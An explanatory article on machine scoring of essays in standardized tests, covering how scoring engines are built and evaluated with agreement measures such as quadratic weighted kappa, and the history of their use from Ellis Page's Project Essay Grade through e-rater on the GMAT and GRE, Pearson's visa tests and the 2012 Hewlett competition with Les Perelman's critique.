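# Machine scoring of essays on standardized tests: how governments adopted, fought over and abandoned it

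## How essays are scored by people and by machines

Machine scoring is the use of software, called a scoring engine, to score written answers on tests. An engine's builders usually take thousands of answers that people have already scored and derive from them a procedure to predict the score a trained person would give a new answer. Research on scoring engines began in the 1960s. Much of their appeal is that they reduce the time and the number of paid readers needed to score large numbers of answers. One round of state reading tests in Texas can produce more than nine million written answers.

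Governments have made opposite decisions about much the same technology. Australia's education ministers abandoned a plan to use machine scoring on their national test. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, forbids using a machine as the sole marker. New Zealand uses a scoring engine for a national literacy test, with people checking part of its output, and Texas and New Jersey use engines for most essays on their state tests. Much of the dispute is about what makes an essay's score correct, and whether agreement with human scorers is enough to show that an engine's score is correct.

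### Scoring by people

A constructed response is an answer, short or essay length, that the student writes rather than chooses from a list. A reader scores it using a rubric, the written criteria and score scale for that question. The Texas essay rubric has two traits, development and organization of ideas (0 to 3 points) and language conventions (0 to 2 points).

Scorers can interpret a phrase like "well developed" differently, so testing agencies illustrate the rubric with examples. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure for STAAR, the state's school test. A committee of educators reads answers from a field test (a trial that doesn't count toward anyone's result) and agrees on "anchor" answers that clearly exemplify each score point. New scorers study the anchors, practice on further examples with notes explaining each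 score, and must pass a qualification set before they may score.

Second readings catch some of the remaining error. The Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the scoring rules for that year's reading and language arts tests. Two people read every essay sent for human scoring, and their scores on each trait are added together. If the two scores on a trait differ by more than a point, an expert reads the essay, and the expert's score, doubled, replaces the sum. A second reader scores only a quarter of the short answers, and an expert settles any difference.

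Even so, two trained readers often disagree. In the state's random sample from spring 2024, they gave an essay the same trait score 60 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the grade and the trait, even though the scales had only three or four possible scores.

Some of this is presumably carelessness, but much of it comes from the task itself. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, distinguishes marking tasks by what the marker has to do. When a rubric specifies one correct answer, the marker only has to check whether the response matches it. With an essay rubric, the marker has to decide which of several descriptions fits best, and an essay with strong ideas in a muddled order may fit two of them about equally well, so there can be a range of legitimate marks. An exam board may declare the most senior examiner's mark "definitive",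 but that does not make it correct in the way that "oxygen" can be the correct answer to a factual question. Williamson therefore prefers to speak of a marker's agreement with the senior examiner rather than of accuracy.

Agreement between human markers also varies at universities, where markers have less training and looser rubrics. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite an older study of British psychology degrees that compared two markers' marks on each compulsory unit. The correlation ranged from 0.47 on one unit to 0.93 on another (1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell in exact proportion).

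Most scripts in England's public exams are read only once, because the marking window is short and double marking is expensive. Williamson reports Newton's explanation that the public tolerates the resulting inconsistency because random error favors nobody, whereas systematic error looks like partiality. A machine that scores consistently removes some random error, but it repeats its mistakes on every similar essay.

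### Building a feature-based engine

A feature-based engine computes text features chosen by its designers and weights them to predict human scores. The Texas engine, which Cambium Assessment operates, combines two models, at least one of which is feature-based.

Developers start building a scoring engine with answers that people have already scored. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas gathered about 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. After live testing began, Cambium refitted the engine on roughly 2,500 to 8,100 essays per question from that year's students.

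A program then turns each answer into numbers, called features. The Texas features include measures of syntax, grammar, spelling, text complexity, paragraphing, sentence variety and some aspects of the answer's meaning. Including essay length can bring an engine's scores closer to human ones even though no rubric awards points for length, and Williamson considers whether to use such features one of the important decisions designers make.

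Next comes the weighting. In the simplest version the predicted score is a weighted sum of the features,

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

where each $x$ is a feature and each $b$ a weight. The software finds the weights that make the squared gaps between predicted and human scores as small as possible over all the training answers. Nothing in this step refers to the rubric. The rubric reaches the engine only indirectly, through the scores that people gave when they applied it and through the designers' choice of features.

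The Texas version is more elaborate because each trait score there is the sum of two readings. Cambium fits one model to the first readers' scores and another to the second readers'. Each model outputs a probability for every possible score, and the software combines the two as if they were independent readers. Suppose that for conventions the first model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent, and the second gives them 10, 60 and 30 percent. A sum of 2 can be 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39. The probability of a sum of 3 is 0.33. The engine assigns the most likely sum, 2, and the student isn't told that 3 was nearly as likely.

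The builders then test the engine on answers it has not processed. Cambium used 70 percent of its scored answers to fit the models and 15 percent for the step that combines them, and kept the last 15 percent for testing. It flagged a question if the engine's rate of exact agreement with people fell more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two people agreed, with similar limits on two other measures. In 2023 the agency described a slightly stricter standard, under which the engine must agree with people as often as people agree with each other. On the random sample of essays, each model matched a human reader about as often as a second human reader did.

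The test answers are "unseen" only in a narrow sense, because they respond to the same question, in the same year, as the training answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* that feature-based engines did well under those conditions but often struggled with other writing contexts or genres.

### Routing and hybrid scoring

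Few agencies let the engine score every answer alone. In hybrid scoring, the engine scores all or most answers and people score a selected share. Sending an answer from the engine to a person is called routing. Deciding which answers to route is as much a policy choice as a statistical one.

In spring 2024, the Texas Education Agency used three rules to decide which answers people would score. About one answer in ten went to people at random, as a check on the engine. Answers with unusual features, such as vocabulary absent from the training answers, went to expert readers. The third rule sent people "low confidence" answers, which are often on the border between two score points. To find them, Cambium fitted a separate model to estimate the chance that the engine's score would match a human one, and selected the bottom tenth. Because Cambium did this both before and after refitting the engine,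 the rule covered 16.5 percent of essays rather than 10. In all, people scored 29 percent of the 3.2 million essays. They did not see the engine's score, and their score was final.

Essays of eight words or fewer get a zero without a human reading them, and so do essays that consist mostly of text copied from the passage or the question. Together, these two groups made up 8.6 percent of essays.

*NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) describes routing about 30 percent of New Zealand scripts because the engine's confidence was low, the score was extreme, or the score was near the cut score (the score that separates one result, such as pass, from another). While the Texas rules select answers that the engine probably scored wrongly, routing near the cut score includes answers that it probably scored correctly, because an error there would change the result.

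Williamson argues that any such scheme can be unfair, because if people and engines weigh essays differently, students whose essays are routed to a person face slightly different criteria from everyone else. The alternative of having a person review every machine score saves no work, and reviewers who can see a score tend to move their own scores toward it. An agency can also have people do the scoring and use the engine to flag large discrepancies for a further reading. This requires much less evidence about the engine, because its score is never used alone.

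### Neural engines and generative models

Newer engines do not use the designers' list of features. A neural engine is a many-layered network that adjusts its internal parameters, sometimes millions of them, until its outputs match the human scores in the training set. Builders can also start with a large language model, which has already processed vast amounts of general text, and "fine-tune" it, meaning train it further on scored answers. A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, can score an essay without this further training, using a prompt that contains the rubric and the essay.

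That last option is attractive because nobody has to collect thousands of human scores for each question. In England, such scores hardly exist before the exam, because papers are new every session and boards almost never try the questions out beforehand. Williamson's comparison, condensed here, shows the drawback.

| | Feature-based engine | Neural engine trained on scored answers | Language model fine-tuned on scored answers | Generative model with a prompt |
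|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert fully trace how a score arose? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the same answer always get the same score? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Do the builders control the training data? | Fully | Fully | Only the scored answers | No |
| Could it pick up bias from human scoring? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could it pick up bias from other training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

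The first row matters when a student disputes a score. With a feature-based engine, an expert can, in principle, show which features raised or lowered it. With the other types, explaining the score requires a separate analysis, which can mislead. Control also matters because the company behind a general-purpose model may update it without saying so, and an agency's evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one.

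The loss of repeatability seems to depend heavily on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), one generative model marked the same 60 physics essays six times with its randomness setting at zero. Only about 10 percent of the essays got the same mark out of 20 in every run. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 94.7 percent of 435 candidates got the same pass or fail result in all four runs. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because pass or fail is a much coarser outcome than a mark out of 20, and the model in the handwriting study assessed 28 separate criteria instead of giving one overall mark.

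### Measuring agreement

Builders of every type of engine usually report how well its scores agree with human scores. Exact agreement is the share of answers on which two scorers give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the share on which their scores are one point apart. Both measures are easy to understand, but they make an engine look better than it is when most essays earn the same score.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is meant to correct for that. It squares each difference between the two scores, so that a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

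$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared differences observed}}{\text{sum of squared differences expected by chance}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Take 100 essays on a scale of 0 to 2. A human reader gives 20 zeros, 60 ones and 20 twos. Engine A scores them like this:

| Human score | Engine A: 0 | Engine A: 1 | Engine A: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
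| 0 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 19 | 62 | 19 | 100 |

Exact agreement is 14 + 50 + 14, or 78 percent. The other 22 essays are each off by one point, so the observed sum is 22. The chance figure is the sum expected if Engine A's 19 zeros, 62 ones and 19 twos were assigned at random. Of the 20 essays the human scored 0, 62 percent (12.4 essays) would then get a 1, adding 1 each to the sum, and 19 percent (3.8 essays) would get a 2, adding 4 each. Doing the same for the essays the human scored 1 or 2 brings the total to 78. QWK is 1 − 22/78, or about 0.72.

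Engine B gives every essay a 1. It has 60 percent exact agreement and is never off by more than a point. But its QWK is 0, because its observed sum is 40 (from the 20 zeros and the 20 twos) and assigning a hundred ones at random also gives 40. Comparing average scores would not reveal the problem, since Engine B's average and the human average are both 1. If two human readers agreed on 65 percent of these essays, Engine B would also fall within the 5.25-point margin that Texas allows on exact agreement.

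Real models can err in a similar way to Engine B. Corsi and colleagues had three leading generative models of early 2026 mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. Averaging their marks did not help, because they shared the same error. The best QWK on the test assignments was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no single model or prompt was best at all three universities.

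QWK also has weaknesses. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) lists its sensitivity to the spread of scores and to the scale. To show the effect of spread, the earlier example can be changed so that the human gives 5 essays a 0, 90 a 1 and 5 a 2. The engine matches 4, 70 and 4 of these scores. It gives a 1 to the remaining essay that the human scored 0 and to the remaining essay scored 2, and it splits the other 20 essays evenly between 0 and 2. Exact agreement is still 78 percent and all 22 misses are still by one point, but QWK drops to 0.42 because chance agreement is high when most essays get the same score.

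The Texas results show the scale effect. For fourth-grade ideas scores, two human readers agreed exactly on 59.6 percent of essays, with a QWK of 0.73. The engine matched the summed human score, which runs on a longer 0-to-6 scale, on only 49.3 percent of essays, yet its QWK was higher, at 0.87. Part of that gain is real, because the sum of two readings is more reliable than either one alone, but the two QWK values are not directly comparable because they come from different scales.

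The conventional labels for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), under which 0.6 to 0.8 counts as "substantial" agreement and anything higher as "almost perfect", are somewhat questionable. They are also of little use for describing machine scoring in general, since Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97 across 65 studies of generative models. Training on local scores tends to help. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites work by Gayed in which an openly available model reached 0.83 after being fine-tuned on 480 essays for an English-language test.

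### Reliability, validity and what hangs on a score

Reliability is how consistently the same work would get the same score. Validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. An engine's scores can be reliable without being valid. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon give the extreme example of an engine that measures only essay length, whose scores would be perfectly reproducible and nearly meaningless. The model in the physics study came close to this. It ranked the essays in much the same order on each run (a correlation of about 0.85), but that order had almost no relation to the human ranking (about 0.1).

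Agreement with people rules out a failure of that sort. It still does not establish validity, for a few separate reasons.

Builders train a scoring engine to imitate human scores and also check it against them. If human scorers overrate neat clichés, an engine that overrates them too will look excellent. Williamson adds that the evidence for the machine's scores can usually be no stronger than the evidence for the human ones. A rescore, in which a person scores an essay again after someone disputes the result, shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was correct. Brister, an official who considered such a dispute in Texas in 2025, made this point in an opinion quoted in News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

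Two scorers can also reach the same mark from different evidence. Corsi and colleagues found that machine marks followed linguistic features of the assignments more strongly than human marks did. A predictor based on such features works as long as fluent or lengthy writing goes along with good thinking, but it may stop working once students and teachers learn which features earn high marks. Williamson argues that if agreement is the only evidence, a testing body can claim that its engine predicts human scores, but not that it judges writing as people do or better than they do.

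High agreement with human scorers can also hide a loss of detail. New Zealand's engine agrees closely with people on each trait, but its scores for content, language and structure come close to being one general score. Dong and Darr found that these three scores correlate with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human scores.

Agreement with human scorers is still the most important single piece of evidence for an engine, and human scoring has never been completely validated either. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who sell AI judging to schools, report that their AI agrees with a human about which of two pieces of creative writing is better 82 to 83 percent of the time, while two humans agree about 85 percent of the time. They also report that the AI's scores rise as children get older, along the curve that earlier research would predict. They are right to look beyond agreement,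 but children's essays presumably get longer with age too, so a program that only counted words might do fairly well on this second test.

How much evidence machine scoring needs depends on the stakes and on how far the machine's score is used on its own. In Texas the stakes are high. After the Dallas rescoring in 2025, seven students at one school moved from fail to pass, which affected whether they had to take remedial classes and whether they were on track to graduate. The same results also affect schools and districts, because the state's A-to-F ratings rest largely on STAAR. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that content experts had reviewed very short typed answers, none of them scored by the engine, and given extra credit to about 27,200 students. This raised the letter grades of nine campuses and five districts, one of which went from 79 to 80, moving from a C to a B. Five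 failing grades in a row at one campus can lead to a state takeover of its whole district.

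## 1966 to 2011: the first engines and the first official uses

Feature-based engines date from December 1964, when Ellis Page, a former high school teacher working at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade (PEG). He published "The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer" in 1966. Page wanted to help teachers, and in *Interested Complicities*, McAllister and White quote his description of humanities teachers as overworked, underpaid and guilty about assigning too little writing. But his first funding came from the College Entrance Examination Board, the testing organization that owns the SAT, which paid for a pilot in February 1965. The US Office of Education gave much more in June 1966.

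### Page's experiment

Page's 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguishes between using a computer to analyze an essay's true qualities and using it simply to reproduce the judgment a person would make, "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". Page started with the second approach and coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is a quality that matters intrinsically to a human reader, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can count that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

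For the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted 30 proxes in each one. A standard regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgments. Some of the individual correlations were surprisingly high:

| Prox | Correlation with teachers' judgments |
|---|---|
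| Variation in word length | 0.53 |
| Average word length | 0.51 |
| Words found on a list of common words | −0.48 |
| Commas | 0.34 |
| Length of essay | 0.32 |
| Apostrophes | −0.23 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 |
| Paragraphs | 0.06 |

Together the 30 proxes correlated with the teachers' judgments at 0.71, so they accounted for about half of the variation in those judgments. By May 1967 Page's team had raised the correlation to 0.77.

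In a harder test, the computer used weights from 138 essays to score 138 others by different students. Page labeled five judges, four teachers and the computer, A to E, printed the correlations among them, and asked readers which was the computer. The ten correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. Each judge's average correlation with the other four fell between 0.50 and 0.57, so the correlations were of little help in identifying the computer.

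So crude a program could score essays about as well as a teacher largely because teachers disagree so much. If any two teachers' scores correlate at 0.5, one teacher's scores will correlate at only about 0.63 with the average of four others. A program that predicts that average at 0.71 therefore matches it better than a single teacher does, and Page wrote that his newest programs apparently outperformed the individual expert. (The 0.71 is a little high, because Page calculated it on the same essays he used to set the weights.) The program can do this without being good at recognizing what the teachers were looking for, because it has no personal quirks to pull its scores away from the average.

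### "What about originality?"

Critics told Page that a computer might manage punctuation but would fail on the student who was really different. To test this, he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays in 1966 for ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay on every trait. The same 30 proxes predicted the creativity ratings (0.71) about as well as the mechanics ratings (0.69).

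The teachers agreed less about creativity. Page therefore adjusted the correlations for chance and for the unreliability of the human ratings, which gave 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. He concluded that the computer's apparent difficulty with creativity came from human limitations rather than the program.

This is a fair reply to the claim that a computer can't predict creativity ratings, but it doesn't show that the program detected originality. None of the 30 proxes measured ideas, and Page acknowledged that his programs "largely ignored order and sequence". Presumably students who wrote original essays also tended to use longer and less common words, and the program gave credit for those words. A student with an original idea and a plain vocabulary would have scored badly, even if the correlations held for the group.

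Page's plan for a "complete" essay grader included routines to parse sentences, work out what each pronoun referred to, reduce the essay to elementary propositions and compare those with a master answer. He knew that four of the most important routines were far from perfected in any existing program, but argued that essay grading could still be useful because, unlike machine translation, it didn't have to account for every nuance of the text.

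Page and two colleagues presented the project at a psychology symposium in 1965. Davis (1965) criticized their papers in *Look Upon Ayodha*, a memorandum for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which later built the best-known engine. According to Haswell, in *Automatons and Automated Scoring*, writing teachers immediately dismissed the work as misguided, trivial and a dead end, then mostly ignored it for decades. Haswell, himself a writing teacher, thinks that was a mistake because it left linguists, psychologists and companies to develop the engines. He also credits Arthur Daigon, one of Page's colleagues, with accurately predicting in 1966 that the first practical use would probably be on writing tests that students never get back, perhaps in large-scale testing.

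Machine scoring took more than thirty years to come into official use. Students wrote by hand, so somebody had to type every essay before a computer could process it. Page told Education Week (1995) that he had put the project aside because "the world was not yet ready for it." By 1995, American schools had about one computer for every ten students, and major tests were adding essays because educators had tired of multiple choice. Those tests typically paid two people to read each essay. Page and his fellow researcher Nancy Petersen pointed out that the two readers' scores correlated at only about 0.50 or 0.60, much the same as in his own experiment.

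### The GMAT: a machine as second reader

In early 1999 the GMAT, the admissions test for business schools, became the first large-scale test to use machine scores for its essays. Its owner, the Graduate Management Admission Council, had let several companies try their software on GMAT essays before choosing e-rater, a feature-based engine from ETS. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *E-rater essay scorer gets test run with GMAT* (1999) describes the arrangement. Each applicant typed two 30-minute essays, and e-rater replaced one of the two people who had previously read each essay. If the two scores differed by more than one point on the six-point scale, another person read the essay. ETS said 97 percent of essays did not need this extra reading.

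The 97 percent figure shows little more than that large disagreements were rare. Even a program like Engine B, which gives every essay the same middling score, would seldom miss by more than a point.

Machine scoring was attractive mostly because it promised to save money and time. McAllister and White write that ETS wanted relief from the rising cost of human scoring, and ETS's own researchers wrote in 2001 of the hope of making essay scoring cheaper. In May 1999, Hubbard, a GMAT essay reader, reported in *e-rating*, a message to an online discussion group, that e-rater had reduced readers' hours and sped up results. Although he was also a scoring leader, he stressed that ETS had told him nothing about how the engine worked.

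The GMAT kept the second-reader design after it moved from e-rater to a rival engine, IntelliMetric. Two human readers still scored the answers to a new question at first, and the engine replaced one of them once there were enough scored answers to build an acceptable model. The test has had no essay since its owner launched a redesigned version in 2023.

### The GRE: a machine as a check

ETS was more cautious with the GRE, the general admissions test for American graduate schools, and did a lot of research before using e-rater on it in 2008.

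*Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) compared e-rater's and human readers' scores with evidence from outside the test. About 1,700 prospective graduate students each wrote two GRE essays and supplied two pieces of undergraduate coursework, which trained readers graded. The coursework grades correlated at 0.31 with one reader's GRE scores, 0.38 with two readers' combined scores, 0.24 with e-rater's scores alone, and 0.33 with the combined scores of one reader and e-rater. Adding e-rater to a single reader therefore raised the correlation by less than a third as much as adding a second reader. On students' grades in writing courses, however, e-rater did nearly as well as the second reader (0.33 against 0.34). One weakness was that e-rater seldom gave very high or very low scores.

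The same team then invited people to fool the engine. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), 27 people, including linguistics professors and assessment specialists, received a description of how e-rater worked and wrote 63 essays, some meant to score higher than they deserved and some lower. *Overview of Automated Scoring for the GRE General Test*, a later ETS summary, acknowledges that the early version could be fooled into giving undeserved high scores, but says ETS has since changed or removed most of the mechanisms responsible. ETS also added filters to catch essays that were off topic or kept repeating the same words.

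A third study, *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010), tested e-rater without its only two content features, which compared an essay's vocabulary with that of high- and low-scoring essays on the same question. Removing them lowered the engine's correlation with a human reader from 0.80 to 0.79 on GRE essays that discuss an issue, and from 0.79 to 0.76 on essays that critique an argument. Two human readers correlated at 0.74 and 0.79 respectively. The researchers concluded that human scorers didn't give content much weight either, but that doesn't follow, because vocabulary is a poor proxy for content and readers may well reward good reasoning that happens to come in fluent prose. Without the content features, ETS could score every question of a given type with a single model and no retraining, and the GRE adopted this approach.

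The choice of how to use the score came out of an analysis of more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. ETS had considered letting e-rater replace one of the two human readers, as on the GMAT. Overall agreement was good enough, but the machine and the readers differed systematically on some groups of test takers, and ETS settled on what it calls a check score. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument*, set out the rules:

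- One person scores the essay, and so does e-rater.
- If the two are within half a point of each other, the person's score stands and the machine's score drops out.
- If they are further apart, a second person reads the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores.
- If the two people differ by more than a point, another person reads it.

Human readers give whole-number scores, but e-rater's scores can be fractional. Suppose a reader gives an essay a 4. If e-rater computes 4.4, the result is 4. If it computes 4.6, a second person reads the essay, and if that person gives it a 5, the result is 4.5, the average of the two human scores. E-rater's score is used only to determine whether a second person reads the essay. If e-rater makes the same mistake as the first reader, the mistake goes uncorrected.

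The idea came from Brent Bridgeman, an ETS researcher. In the 2000s, ETS presented it as a possible way to address the concern that an engine's scores might be less valid for people writing in a second language. ETS expected 41 percent of issue essays and 47 percent of argument essays to need more than one human score. Previously, all of them had. The change would remove more than half of the second readings, but the GMAT's rule had sent only about 3 percent of essays to another person.

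In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017), ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman tested six ways of calculating the score and argued for combining the human and machine scores. The GRE seems to have moved to such a system. ETS's *Understand Scores*, a page for test takers that was online in March 2026, says that essays receive an e-rater score but doesn't give the formula. *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, by the test-preparation company PrepScholar, says that the result is the average of the human and machine scores if they closely agree, and the average of two human scores if they don't.

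| Arrangement | What brings in another person | What the final score contains |
|---|---|---|
| GMAT from 1999 | Person and engine differ by more than 1 point | Human and machine scores, unless another reader is needed |
| GRE from 2008 | Person and engine differ by more than 0.5 points | Human scores only |
| GRE more recently, according to PrepScholar | Person and engine do not "closely agree" | Average of human and machine scores, or of two human scores |

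ETS also began using e-rater on the TOEFL, its English test for foreign university applicants, in 2009. The machine's score counted toward the result alongside a person's.

### Colleges and states

By the early 2000s, public colleges were buying machine scores to decide which writing course a new student should take. The College Board's placement product, WritePlacer, ran on IntelliMetric. Haswell complains that colleges were "stampeding" to use such scores with virtually no evidence that they were valid for placement. His example is El Paso Community College, in one of the poorest parts of the United States, which set aside $140,000 in 2003 for the College Board's placement products. A wrong placement could set a student back a semester, but it attracted much less attention than a wrong admissions score would have.

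State school tests came next. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required states to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school. It did not require a writing test, but it greatly increased the amount of testing that states had to pay for. It also tied consequences for schools to the results, so states needed them quickly. Multiple-choice questions were the cheap way to comply, and a state that also wanted essays had to pay readers or find a substitute for them.

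Indiana was the first state to try machine scoring. By 2005 it was using an engine to score essays in an online English test for eleventh graders, mainly to save money and return results sooner. West Virginia and Utah were machine scoring their state writing tests by about 2010.

### English tests for visas

In the 1990s the psychologists Thomas Landauer and Peter Foltz developed the Intelligent Essay Assessor, the engine later used to decide visa cases. It was not derived from Page's engine and uses a technique called latent semantic analysis. The technique maps which words tend to occur together in a large body of text, then measures how close an essay's map is to that of a target text, rather than matching individual words. Foltz was grading his own psychology students' essays with a prototype by 1996. Pearson, the education company, bought the business in 2004.

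Five years later Pearson launched the Pearson Test of English Academic, in which software alone scored both the writing and the speaking. Australia accepted the test for student visas from 2011 and later for skilled migration. ETS had not been willing to go nearly that far. A person always read the essay on the GMAT and the GRE, and ETS (2013) noted that testing programs with serious consequences, such as those for admissions or professional licenses, typically use more than one human rater for each answer.

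The best-known dispute, in 2017, was about speech. An Irish vet working in Australia, a native English speaker with two degrees, scored 74 on the speaking part of Pearson's test when she needed 79 for permanent residence. She blamed the software. Pearson denied any error and pointed out that the immigration department had set a very high requirement. She and Pearson may both have had a point, since even a fairly accurate engine will put some fluent speakers a few points below a mark that high. The department had chosen the cut score and Pearson's engine had produced the 74, so neither had made the whole decision. No examiner had listened to her, so none could explain the result. In 2025 Pearson added human raters for part of the scoring.

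## 2012 to 2014: a vendor competition and the campaign against it

By 2012 most American states had adopted the Common Core, shared standards for English and mathematics, and were preparing to replace their school tests at about the same time. They were developing the new tests through two consortia, the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) and Smarter Balanced. The tests, due in the 2014–15 school year, were to include far more writing than the old ones. Paying people to read it all would be expensive, and Smarter Balanced had assumed when it began work in 2010 that machines would score all of it.

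### The Hewlett competition

The Hewlett Foundation, a charity that funds education among other causes, wanted states to test more writing. It thought that many school systems left essays out because human scoring was slow and expensive, so it offered $100,000 for software that could reliably grade essays on state tests. The two consortia supported the competition. Together they worked with 44 state education departments, and they had recently received $365 million from the federal government. An opinion piece in Education Week later described the competition's aim as better tests "at a lower price point". The foundation said it hoped that if software proved as reliable as people, states would accept it more readily and depend less on paid readers.

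The prize money went to the winners of an open contest on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. Quillen (2012) reported in *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced* that three teams shared it and that the 11 winners had backgrounds in fields such as particle physics and data analysis. But the consortia were more likely to buy from established companies, and a separate demonstration of those companies' engines got most of the attention.

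Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, chaired the competition's academic advisory board. He had worked under Ellis Page. With Ben Hamner, a data scientist, he compared the engines of nine vendors, including ETS and Pearson, and presented the results in April 2012 as *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays*. Three states from each consortium had supplied student essays, according to Education Week (2012).

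The study's main critic was Les Perelman, a retired director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), first presented in March 2013, reports that the six states provided 22,029 answers to eight questions. The vendors built their models on 60 percent of the answers, and the comparison used 4,343 of the rest, between 304 and 601 per question.

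Two people had usually scored each answer, and each state had its own way of turning their scores into one official, or "resolved", score. The engines had to predict the resolved score. Shermis and Hamner then compared how closely the engines agreed with the resolved score to how closely the two readers agreed with each other. Question 2 appears twice in the table because its readers gave one score for ideas and style and another for language conventions.

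| Question | Resolved score | Exact agreement: two readers | Exact agreement: median engine | QWK: two readers | QWK: median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of both | 64% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | First reader's | 76% | 68% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, conventions | First reader's | 73% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of the two | 72% | 69% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of the two | 76% | 65% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
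| 5 | Higher of the two | 59% | 68% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of the two | 63% | 64% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Sum of both | 28% | 12% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Sum, or a third reader's decision | 29% | 16% | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Shermis and Hamner concluded that machine scoring was "capable of producing scores similar to human scores". The publicity went further. A University of Akron press release described "virtually identical levels of accuracy", and Jaison Morgan, whose consulting firm helped run the competition, told New Scientist that the result "blew away everyone's expectations".

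The results in the table are much more mixed than that. The median engine did better than the human readers on five of the nine scores when measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), but worse on seven of the nine when measured by exact agreement, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Perelman's critique

Perelman's first complaint was that many of the answers were not essays. Answers to five of the eight questions averaged between 99 and 173 words, about the length of a paragraph. The rubrics for questions 3 to 6 rewarded understanding of a reading passage and gave no credit for writing ability, and the materials for two of these questions called them reading tests. One asked what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there, and its scoring notes listed the acceptable obstacles. Perelman had taken only one programming class, in 1967, but was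 fairly confident that he could write a program to score it by counting key phrases. The organizers had also removed the paragraph breaks from every answer, so no engine could use them to judge how a student had organized an essay.

All this is correct, so the study tested essay scoring on only about half of its questions. The organizers had an excuse, since they had spent three months asking every state for longer essays, and the states that supplied the short ones classified them as essays. A state that wanted to score short answers about a reading passage could still learn something from the results. But the headlines were about essays, and the median engine beat the human readers on both measures only on questions 5 and 6, the two reading tests.

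Perelman's most important objection was that the study compared each human reader with the other reader but compared the engines with the resolved score. For questions 3 to 6, that score was the higher of the two readings, which gives an engine an advantage unrelated to judging writing.

Suppose an essay is on the border between 3 and 4, and each reader is equally likely to give it either score. The four possible pairs are 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4. The readers agree in two of the four cases, or 50 percent of the time. The higher score is 4 in three of the four, so an engine that always gives such essays a 4 will match the resolved score 75 percent of the time. The readers could not do this, because they were asked to score the essay rather than guess the higher of two scores. An engine trained on resolved scores will learn to give higher scores than the readers, and these engines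 apparently did. On question 5 the two readers' average scores were 2.31 and 2.35, the average resolved score was 2.51, and the engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

Perelman's case is weaker on questions 1, 7 and 8, where the engines had to predict the sum of two readers' scores and neither exact agreement nor QWK gives a fair comparison. He pointed out that on question 1 the readers' exact agreement was 17 points higher than the best engine's. But the readers used a scale of 1 to 6, while the sums ran from 2 to 12. If both readers gave a 4, they agreed, but an engine that predicted 7 instead of 8 missed. The longer scale therefore makes the engines look worse on exact agreement. It tends to make them look better on QWK, as in the Texas results, and the sum of two readings is also a more reliable target than a single reading.

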